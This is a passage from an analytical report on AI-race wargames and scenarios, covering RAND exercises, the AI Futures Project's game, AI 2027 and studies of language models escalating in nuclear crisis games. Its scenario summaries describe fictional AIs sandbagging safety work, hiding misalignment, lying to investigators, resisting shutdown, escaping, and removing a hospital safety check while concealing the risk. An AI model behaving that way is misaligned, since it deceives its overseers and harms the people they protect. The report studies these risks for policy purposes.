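*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario that most resembles an AI race. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

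In both turns, the players receive an alarming claim that they can't easily check. They know China's decision, budget and twelve-month deadline, but not whether any programme could meet it. The deadline could be a careful estimate by Chinese engineers or a target a politician chose because it sounded good. The players also know what the American company says it has achieved, but not whether this amounts to AGI. Experts disagree about how to define AGI, so the company could be reporting its test results truthfully and still be far from a system that would change the balance of power. It also has a reason to describe those results favourably, because it is asking for help.

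Predd and colleagues report that the players saw they had to judge the technical claims behind both the Chinese timeline and the company's request, and that they wanted the government to be able to follow advanced AI development at home and abroad. Their recommendations in the meantime depended on several other judgments.

One was how much time they had, which depended on what each player took AGI to be. A player who imagines a system that will soon improve itself may think the president has weeks to act, while one who imagines a very capable office assistant may see no emergency. Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever reached it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

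Players also debated how exactly a Chinese AGI would endanger the United States, and they wanted a quick way to assess whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Their views on this affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI development but could destabilise relations with China.

The invented payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma show why this fact matters so much. In that table, A gets 1 if both sides go fast and 0 if only B does. The players learn from the intelligence report that China, or B, has decided to go fast, so they must choose between 1 and 0 and should go fast too. But the 0 reflects an assumption that coming second is very bad. If the leader's advantage soon fades, being careful while China rushes might be worth 1.5, more than the 1 from racing. Evidence that a lead would be temporary could therefore justify caution even if China were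 certain to race. Evidence that the 12-month deadline was unrealistic would help less, because it would give the players more time but China would still be trying.

The players also differed in what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended accelerating American progress or countering China's. Those who emphasised safety risks were willing to give up an absolute advantage over China to reach an entente, an understanding between rivals, for the sake of long-term human security. Both groups had the same incomplete briefings, so missing information did not push everyone towards speed. Players acted on the fears they had arrived with, and the balance of recommendations therefore probably depended a good deal on whom RAND had invited.

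#### What the players offered the companies

Many players did want to accelerate. When they discussed what was holding American AI companies back, they often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. This complicates the suspicion that secrecy speeds up a race, because here secrecy was slowing the companies down.

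The players wanted a framework that would let the government and the companies work together more closely as AI became more powerful. In the meantime, the government had to respond to a company that was asking for support and was also the main source of information about whether it deserved any.

Suppose the government loses 1 unit by supporting the company, whether or not the company's claim is true. Refusing loses nothing if the claim is false but 10 units if it is true, because the United States gives up a real lead. If officials think the claim has probability *p* of being true, the expected loss from refusing is 10*p*. They should support the company whenever *p* is above 0.1, so the company only needs to convince them that its claim has more than a one in ten chance of being true. If they believe losing the lead would mean a loss of 100 units, the threshold falls to one in a hundred.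 The numbers are invented, but they show how a company can profit from knowing more than the government does. The more officials fear losing the lead to China, the less evidence the company needs to win their support. An independent test of the system would let officials refuse a false claim without risking the loss of a real lead.

RAND's scenario writers chose the Chinese budget, the deadline and the company's request. A company that asked for help to pause safely, or an intelligence report that China had rejected a crash programme, would have led to a different discussion. The six runs are evidence of how people reason once they have heard that a race is on, but not of how likely a government is to hear it.

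### Cyber Surprise: why waiting for better intelligence is costly

In Cyber Surprise, China already has a powerful AI system, whereas in Two Moonshots it has only decided to try to build one. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an account of RAND's report in a pro-growth newsletter, describes six sessions held in 2025. In the scenario, US intelligence learns that China has developed LING MAO, an AI system that can analyse and write code and repair security flaws. American agencies have long had access to Chinese networks, but they begin to lose it as LING MAO repairs the flaws.

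Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Taiwan suffers crippling disruptions just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence points towards Beijing but does not prove the Chinese state is responsible. LING MAO could be acting outside its operators' control, or someone else could be exploiting the confusion.

The crisis is an unusually clear example of the security dilemma. It begins when China fixes flaws in its own software. This is an almost purely defensive step, but the players saw it as a loss of American power because the United States had been relying on those flaws.

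Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging the Chinese system or exploiting their remaining access before it disappeared. Others suggested intelligence operations to acquire the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which could justify taking risks even if China might retaliate.

Suppose the United States can enter 100 Chinese networks and loses access to a fifth of the remaining ones each day. If officials spend a week finding out what LING MAO can do, they will have access to only 21 networks. They would have better intelligence to guide their choice, but would have lost most of their options. In Two Moonshots, by contrast, players had at least some of China's 12 months to check the claims.

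The players lacked reliable intelligence about LING MAO's capabilities and about how advanced comparable American models were. The second gap is more surprising, since American companies presumably had that information. Sharing it could have pushed the players in either direction. If they had learned that an American model could do the same work, they could have expected to protect their own networks and perhaps find new ways into Chinese ones. The loss would have looked more temporary, and they would have had less reason to strike at once. But if they had learned that American models were a year behind, stealing LING MAO might have looked even more attractive, because it would have given them an equivalent system without the wait.

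Theft was also among the most common events in Intelligence Rising. Players in RAND's exercises also thought of stealing a rival's model, which carries some weight because the exercises had different rules and no victory conditions, and some of the players were former senior national security officials. However, recommending a theft in a two-hour discussion is much easier than carrying one out, and the players had prepared courses of action to help them choose, which may have included theft.

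#### What to reveal

Cyber Surprise also makes it hard to decide what to disclose. If the United States sabotages LING MAO through one of its remaining entry points, China may discover that entry point. To convince its allies that Beijing is behind the attacks, the United States may have to show them evidence from the same networks. Saying nothing protects these sources but leaves banks and telecommunications companies to defend themselves against a threat they don't understand.

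European officials faced a version of this problem in a separate set of exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials debated whether to keep threat intelligence within small groups of trusted allies or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. They thought that giving specific, practical information to those most exposed during the crisis was more useful than a broad warning or silence. This kind of disclosure may also give away less, because a bank can act on a list of systems to patch without knowing how the government obtained it.

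### Robot Insurgency: what changed when the players learned the truth

Unlike the players in Cyber Surprise, those in Robot Insurgency found out who was responsible. Smith and colleagues describe four runs, which began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government can't tell who did it. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

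During the first turn, players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would have to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI agents from spreading. The players recognised that it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while also seeking its help.

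Players didn't know who had launched the attack, and a wrong guess could start a war with the country whose help the United States needed most. They also didn't know whether more attacks were coming, and said this uncertainty would make them favour more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if that action was disruptive.

When the players learned in the second turn that AI agents were responsible, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing, preferably one set up before the crisis. This is the best evidence in RAND's exercises that learning one fact can lead players to treat a rival as a partner, but the second briefing also made the crisis much worse, which may explain some of their enthusiasm for cooperation.

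The players also found options that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. A government that has prepared these measures can do something useful on the first day, before it decides whether it is at war.

Clear information about the danger from rogue agents did not persuade every player to slow AI development. In all four runs, at least some players responded by arguing that the United States would need AI to defend itself against attacks by AI. They wanted plans to develop and deploy such defences rapidly.

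Smith and colleagues suggest that some future groups may be able to identify the attacker quickly. If RAND gave this ability to randomly chosen groups, it could compare them with the rest. The existing runs don't allow this comparison, partly because the researchers made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action as they gained experience.

### Companies that know more than the government

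Companies held much of the information about AI that the players wanted. In Robot Insurgency, players noted that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector, so the government might need partnerships with AI companies to analyse the rogue agents. It would also need information from the owners and operators of the networks the agents had entered.

The European exercises add a government with a financial stake in the company. Shamir and colleagues ran one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. Restricting the model would mean admitting that the government had failed to govern it properly, and it would damage a company the state regards as a strategic asset.

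The officials had no trustworthy way to evaluate FlowGPT's risks themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased assessments. The developer wanted to protect its business, and the government had its own reasons to hope the assessments were right. A commercial interest can therefore affect a government's decision even if no one from the company lobbies. The officials wanted independent technical capacity and a structured way to get information from developers. Public funding made the state reluctant to act, but it could also help, because a government can make its money conditional on the developer sharing what it knows.

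In the second turn, a competing model appears with equivalent capabilities and few safety constraints. It is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights and anyone can download and run it. The government loses the leverage it had in the first turn because criminals could switch to this model if the government restricted FlowGPT. The restriction would still hurt the national champion. In this scenario, openness increases the drawbacks of a cautious policy and makes it less effective.

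*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought AI transforms biological threats or only amplifies existing ones. They debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular dangerous actors, and recognised that security could conflict with scientific and commercial progress.

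If a model makes possible an attack that would otherwise be out of reach, the case for restricting it is strong, even if the restriction considerably burdens legitimate researchers and paying customers. But that burden brings little benefit if the attackers could have done nearly the same thing without the model. A government therefore needs to know how much the model helps attackers. The developer may have tested this, but it loses sales if the model helps them a lot.

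RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) covers 26 games based on two scenarios, Business and Civil Society and Economic Crisis. The players, who included business leaders, repeatedly worried that a few companies controlling transformative AI could resist oversight and capture political processes. They also found no easy answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen domestic instability, while slowing down risked losing economic and geopolitical ground. RAND recommends playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, with measures ranging from routine information sharing to emergency intervention. Because the report combines the two scenarios, it is hard to tell how much of this came from Business and Civil Society.

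Secrecy may also reduce public trust in companies and governments. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven games in which China exploits American grievances about AI, including job losses and safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players concluded that China's messages worked because their recipients already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. Among other measures, RAND recommends that AI companies make credible safety commitments and that the government gain more visibility into advanced AI development.

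### A rival that cannot respond

In the Principals Committee format, all the players represent the US government. A scenario writer decides whether China announces a programme, patches its networks or runs an influence campaign, and nobody plays Chinese officials who have to respond to the American decision.

The lack of a live Chinese team matters most for Two Moonshots. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, warned that an American project modeled on the Manhattan Project "might spur the Chinese to race us there". He also warned that a moratorium could let China or another country race ahead. A live Chinese team might have responded to American acceleration by doubling its budget, or admitted privately that the 12-month deadline was never realistic.

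The missing team makes the players' two main options, acceleration and an entente with China, look better than they might be, because China could not accelerate in return or refuse the entente. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate game for exploring how national leaders behave towards one another as AGI arrives, and Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the American and Chinese choices mathematically.

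Other RAND researchers share the concern about what governments believe. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race would be dangerous for the United States if states expected the first to achieve AGI to gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. It recommends making the country more resilient and better able to counter AI-enabled military threats, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger added that there is much room for misunderstanding because everything depends on expectations about the future. This fits Two Moonshots, where players who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted the more aggressive response. It is hardly independent confirmation, though, since Mueller also co-wrote the Societal Warfare report and works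 for RAND, which runs the games.

Companies can't respond either. The company in Two Moonshots asks for support, but no player has to answer to its investors or worry about a competitor three months behind. It can't reject the government's conditions, offer to let inspectors in, or exaggerate its results a little more when officials hesitate. The exercises can therefore show how a commercial claim affects a government that can't check it, but not whether profit would have made the company move faster.

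## The AI Futures Project's exercises: a leading company, a rival state and a decision to slow down

In RAND's exercises, nobody played China or the companies. The AI Futures Project's exercise has players for both, and another plays the AI systems, which may be working against everyone else. The group has also published scenarios, which are stories written by its members and collaborators, and a policy recommendation in July 2026, but only the exercises show what players did when they had a choice.

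### How the exercise works

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for eight to 14 people. It starts in April 2027 in the timeline of *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in April 2025. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, only faster and more cheaply. China is close behind and has stolen the weights. The group starts there because it considers this the last point at which its scenario is anywhere near a robust prediction. It also expects governments to start considering extreme measures from then on.

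In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes an afternoon simulation with about a dozen players. Two played the US president and his chief of staff, and one man played everyone who works on AI safety. A member of the AI 2027 team facilitated. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI systems improved at the scenario's predicted pace.

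Adler played the AI. He began by rolling dice to find out what his character valued, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to give an AI system the goals its developers intend. A system with other goals is misaligned. Adler's roll made him an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. He points out that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. (The group uses "superintelligence" for AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.)

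If AI systems take over in many sessions, this partly reflects how often the organisers' dice produce a hostile AI, so it isn't evidence that real systems will be hostile. The humans' decisions are more informative, because the players have to decide how far to trust a system whose goals they can't see.

### What the group reports about its sessions

The AI Futures Project gives different figures for how many exercises went into the scenario. *About Us* gives "more than a dozen", with hundreds of different people, while *AI 2027* gives approximately 25. At eight to 14 players each, 25 exercises would have involved 200 to 350 people and a dozen 96 to 168, so the higher number fits "hundreds" better. The group has now run more than 30. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

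The AI Futures Project reports aggregate results only in a few sentences on its *About Us* page. Most sessions end with someone developing superintelligence. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with the power. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have escalated to a world war. The page gives no counts and doesn't include how often anyone agreed to slow down, which would be the most relevant figure here.

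The exercise's setup made some of these results almost certain. It opens just after China has stolen an AI system, so further hacking is unsurprising. The facilitator also advances AI capabilities on the scenario's schedule, so players reach superintelligence by December 2027 unless they do something drastic. The governments' passivity is more informative, because the rules don't require it and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising also observed it.

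The exercises and the scenario can't confirm each other, because the early sessions helped the group write *AI 2027* and the later ones start from a point within it.

### Two sessions with one cautious government

One player has compared two sessions in which the organisers made a different government cautious each time. The contrast is interesting, but it comes from one person's account of two afternoons, and other things surely differed between them.

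In the first session, the US executive was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was worried and competent, and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected the real ones to, and the AIs won easily.

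The player's explanation is bargaining power. The United States had far more compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI) and more influence abroad. When the United States proposed a pause, China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. But China had nothing to offer when it proposed a pause to a leader who wasn't worried about losing control of AI. It couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

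Some invented numbers illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose safe control of superintelligence is worth 100, losing the race is worth nothing, and a deal to slow down and share the benefits is worth 50 to each side. The United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race, but there is a probability *r* that the winner's AI takes over and nobody gets anything. Racing is worth 80(1 − *r*) to the United States, so it should prefer the deal only if *r* is above 37.5%. Racing is worth at most 20 to China, so China should take the deal whatever it believes about *r*.

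In this example, evidence that AI is dangerous can change the outcome only if it persuades the leader, the United States, because China would have signed the deal anyway. A narrower lead makes the leader easier to persuade. If the United States had only a 60% chance of winning, it should prefer the deal once *r* is above about 17%.

In "Optimal China", the American companies didn't get the evidence. They mainly tested for flagrantly bad behaviour, but this AI sought power within some ethical limits and was very persuasive, so it could win influence over people without doing anything the safety tests would catch. For part of the game, the best model wasn't public, and one AI with nearly half the world's compute was far ahead of the rest. The public later had access to the most advanced systems, but this didn't change the outcome.

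Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively and pushed for a deal earlier. The session began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. The organisers had told the American executive in the first session to be cautious, so the pause was partly their idea. The two sessions suggest that a cautious leader can get an agreement more easily than a cautious follower, but not that leaders tend to be cautious.

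### From a secret system to a vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a story, so it contains no observations of anyone's behaviour. It is useful because it gives a detailed account of how secrecy and competition might reinforce each other. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote much of the prose. They first wrote an ending in which the race continues, because it seemed most plausible, and then one in which a slowdown leaves humans in control. They recommend neither ending, although they think slowing down is the better of the two choices. When they published it, 2027 was the year they thought most likely, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

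The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain. Its domestic rivals are three to nine months behind it, and DeepCent, China's best AI company, is about six months behind. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its new model, Agent-2, might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. OpenBrain decides not to release the model. This looks responsible, but the company also wants the model for its own research, which now goes three times as fast.

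OpenBrain's profit motive is unusual. It gives up sales of its best product because getting further ahead is worth more to it. It can do this because its older models already beat the competition. A company in this position has little commercial reason to tell the public what it has built.

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2's full capabilities secret, but China knows about them through spies who have been inside the company for years. The only others who know are the immediate team, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen US officials. In February, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government, partly because the executive branch is the only actor that could still stop the company. China steals the model's weights shortly afterwards. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

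The theft leads to tighter security, which makes safety worse. Under a defence contract, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance. Some people who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or influence because the company fears they will become whistleblowers. Allies also learn little. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so it can use a model internally for months without telling the British government.

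Commercial competition then undoes some of this secrecy. In July, the trailing American companies release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing a smaller, cheaper version of its newest system. The public now has a rough idea of what is going on, though it still doesn't know about the best models.

By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned and hiding this. Researchers notice that Agent-4 gets better at some safety work when they add random noise to it, almost as if it had been putting effort into doing the work badly. Tools that monitor its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception. None of this is proof. The safety team asks OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent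 is only two months behind.

A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, allies discover they have been seeing obsolete models, and the government puts officials on an Oversight Committee that runs OpenBrain jointly with the company's executives. The committee must choose between continuing at nearly full speed and slowing down.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its expertise in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the intended goals. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, and the copies tell lies that contradict one another because they can no longer coordinate. These contradictions are enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

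The pause lets DeepCent catch up, because Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70, while its safer replacement manages barely 20. To protect what is left of the lead, the president uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' executives get seats on the committee in return. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States therefore makes up for the pause by ending competition at home. Diplomats discuss a deal with China in December, but neither government trusts the other to keep it, and at first they do nothing.

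A leak, rather than an official disclosure, makes the pause possible. Before the leak, people with reasons to object didn't know about the danger, and those who knew about it mostly had reasons to carry on. I find this the most plausible part of the story, but the public could just as easily have lost interest after a week. In Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying its final system, although earlier pauses often helped. The vote in *AI 2027* comes before superintelligence exists, so it is closer to one of those earlier pauses.

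### What changes when three companies are a month apart

A company with a small lead can hardly slow down on its own without losing that lead. If OpenBrain's nearest domestic rival is six months behind, OpenBrain can spend a month on a safer model, make no other progress, and still lead by five months. But if the rival is one month behind, it catches up in that time, and a second such month puts OpenBrain behind.

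The AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 only a month behind it. Each of the three companies feels it would lose to the others if it slowed down.

The small lead also changes what the companies do with their models. In the spring of 2027, some executives want more time to fix flaws and would rather use their compute for research. Others argue that the first company to market will get the revenue and investment to keep building data centres. They win the argument, and the companies release systems that can automate a large fraction of software engineering. NeuroMorph's model later updates software that dispenses medication in a hospital network. It removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. It had identified the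 risk of an overdose but didn't tell the engineers.

This is the most direct route from profit to danger in any of the group's scenarios. The deaths also lead to a slowdown. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, and Congress requires companies to submit their most advanced models for national security tests. At that point, Elaris devotes 7% of its compute to safety and OpenBrain, the leader, devotes 3%.

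Commercial reward works in the other direction for Elaris. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph adopt a technique that lets models reason more efficiently, but in a form humans can't read. Elaris holds back at first because it finds that the technique makes bad behaviour harder to catch and it values its reputation for reliability, and it falls behind as a result. It adopts the technique later, once NeuroMorph's safety research lets it do so without the same problems.

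A narrow commercial lead makes it harder for any one company to stop, but a government also loses less by stopping one of them. In *AI 2027*, shutting down Agent-4 sends OpenBrain back to its older models while it trains a safer one. With three companies close together, the government can shut down Agent-4 and still have Elaris's model, which is less capable but looks more trustworthy. The President does this after the Department of Energy and other experts test Agent-4 and find it more likely than not to be misaligned.

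It has drawbacks, however. China secretly benefits from a stolen copy of Agent-4, and the United States falls behind for the first time. The government forces the transfer of most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which has already absorbed NeuroMorph, so the three-way competition ends in much the same consolidation as in *AI 2027*. The escaped Agent-4 helps push the world close to war. The story ends with a treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months and a secret bargain that leaves humans with a quarter of space.

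We can't attribute these differences to the smaller lead. The author also made alignment slightly easier, the US government more competent and AI systems more persuasive, and he let Agent-4 resist its shutdown. He writes that he put little emphasis on the extra racing pressure because OpenBrain spent only 3% on safety in *AI 2027* anyway, so the scenario may understate the harm from close competition. He also gives a lot of weight to the benefits of early release, which he thinks makes society more aware of what AI can do. One reader doubted this, and guessed that an AI would have to accidentally kill about 10,000 people before public attitudes shifted that much.

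Kokotajlo's comment on the scenario is the closest available evidence of what happens in the exercises. He thought the scenario's several months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty were a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar things happen "quite often" in the exercises. If so, players reach agreements more often than one would guess from *About Us*. "Quite often" could mean a third of the sessions or most of them, because the AI Futures Project doesn't give the number. It also doesn't describe how well the treaties held.

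### The proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040

*AI 2040*, which the group calls Plan A, is a scenario that describes what the group thinks governments should do, without claiming that they will. In the story, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it by ten years. Lawfare calls the method "scenario scrutiny", in which writers test a policy by working out in detail how it might unfold. This can reveal steps missing from the policy, but not whether a government would follow it.

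Axios' *First look* summarises the plan's main parts as a slower research timeline, more openness from AI companies, and power spread over more companies and countries. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies would have to disclose everything except the model weights so that outsiders could check their safety work. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the basic case for the deal is that both countries could take the time they need without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

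Transparency would change both quantities in the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report. Each side would have better evidence about whether the other was being careful, which would raise *q*, its confidence in the other's restraint. A company that had to publish its methods would also gain less by going fast alone, because rivals could copy them, which would lower *w*. In *AI 2027*, a company holds back its best system to get further ahead, a strategy that would no longer work under Plan A.

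Under the plan, companies could still build data centres and make money selling AI services, and Rodriguez and Cox note that economic growth would still be very fast during the slowdown. But companies would lose the chance to be first by a wide margin, which may be exactly what some of their investors are paying for. A company whose methods are worth billions has a reason to resist publishing them, and so does the leading country, because publication would eliminate much of its lead over China. Both would lose less if independent auditors reviewed the methods and kept what they learned confidential, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

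In the debate that followed the announcement, one critic argued that publishing research is itself the danger. He said researchers might discover a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and if they published it, limits on large data centres wouldn't help. He pointed out that most advances in AI came from openly shared ideas, such as those in the 2017 Google paper behind today's language models. He wanted security clearances, criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge, and a constant presence of Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

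Another commenter replied that this would leave both governments knowing the efficient method, and each could run it in secret. Under open research, outsiders would at least know the method existed. The group answered that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims, though it was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could limit the downsides. It also pointed out that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow down new methods.

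A different criticism is that Plan A lets the supply of compute grow while holding back progress in methods. One commenter preferred the reverse and thought that heavy limits on compute alone could gain 15 to 30 years. The disagreement depends partly on how much researchers can discover without large experiments. If nearly all progress needs a lot of compute, limiting chips would slow research directly and give inspectors something physical to count. But if a small team can make the breakthrough, neither approach offers much protection.

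One defender of Plan A in the debate said the plan assumes the slowdown will eventually break down, so it aims for safety research to get far enough ahead first. But if the treaty collapsed after three years, open research would have left dozens of companies near the frontier with similar methods, all free to race and with even smaller leads than in the three-company scenario. In Intelligence Rising, public research often brought several teams to the final level at once. The case for openness in Plan A therefore depends heavily on the limits that come with it.

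Politics may be the larger obstacle. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. The humans won the session in which a cautious American government led a pause, in a scenario similar to Plan A. But that exercise assumed the kind of government that Plan A would need in reality.

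## Language models as players: how much the stated goal decides the outcome

The AI Futures Project made the American government cautious in one session of its game and the Chinese government cautious in another, and each session occupied a roomful of people for an afternoon. Language models can play every role in such a game, so a researcher can run it hundreds of times in a few hours. She can also change one sentence in one player's briefing and keep everything else the same, which she can't do with people because they remember the last game and no two groups are alike.

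### What a game without people can show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models produce data about models and provide little evidence of how people would behave. Human players bring knowledge of how their institutions work, beliefs they may never have put into words, and a tolerance for risk shaped by their careers. They can also explain their decisions in the debrief. A model will give reasons if asked, but those reasons may not be the ones that produced its move.

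In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, defend such games because they expect governments to make more and more decisions with AI advice. How models behave in a crisis would then matter even if people would behave differently. But they warn that running a game a thousand times measures a model's behaviour precisely without removing its bias, such as a tendency towards aggression. To detect the bias, researchers have to compare the model with something else, such as other models or people.

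*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario's framing strongly affected the models' behavior.

Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This is a particular problem for AI race games because people have written so much about a race between the United States and China. A model playing an American developer may race because companies in those accounts do.

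### Payne's nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to these games. It tested five off-the-shelf models in a wargame, scored how far their actions escalated the conflict, and found that several tended to escalate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in games of up to 40 turns.

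Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do from a list of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed.

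In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear posturing. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent.

Some of the escalation was accidental. Payne gave nuclear-level actions a 5–15% chance of turning out one to three steps more extreme than the model had chosen. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 got there twice by accident after choosing less extreme nuclear actions. Payne counts these accidents as all-out wars, so the 95% figure may also include some accidents.

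The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action on a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who answered an invasion with a diplomatic protest therefore lost territory. Payne also designated one side the aggressor in every game. In one game, Claude explained its move by writing, "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now."

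GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. If the effect is real, it matters for AI races, since players who believe a rival will reach AGI within 12 months also have a deadline.

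The games also cast doubt on the idea that knowing a rival better leads to restraint. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents learned that it would hold back, so they escalated. Under Payne's rules, a player could gain by escalating against a restrained opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, A likewise gains 2 by going fast if B is careful, but only 1 if B is also fast. In such a game, convincing a rival that you'll be careful gives it more reason to go fast.

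### What happened when Red received an objective

After reading these studies, League and Dawson expected their own AI players to escalate. They set up a crisis between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute, and ran three versions of it.

In the first version, the players set their own agendas. Over several turns they avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance somewhat in its favour. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

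League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets and not from the models' dispositions, but they ran each version only a few times and warn that this can't settle the matter. Their games also differed from Payne's in format as well as in goals, because players could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a list. A list with many nuclear options might encourage players to use them. *Shall We Play a Game?*, a 2025 review of 100 studies by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, treats players' creative freedom as a basic way of classifying wargames. (Mahajan also directed the Georgia Tech exercise.)

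| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
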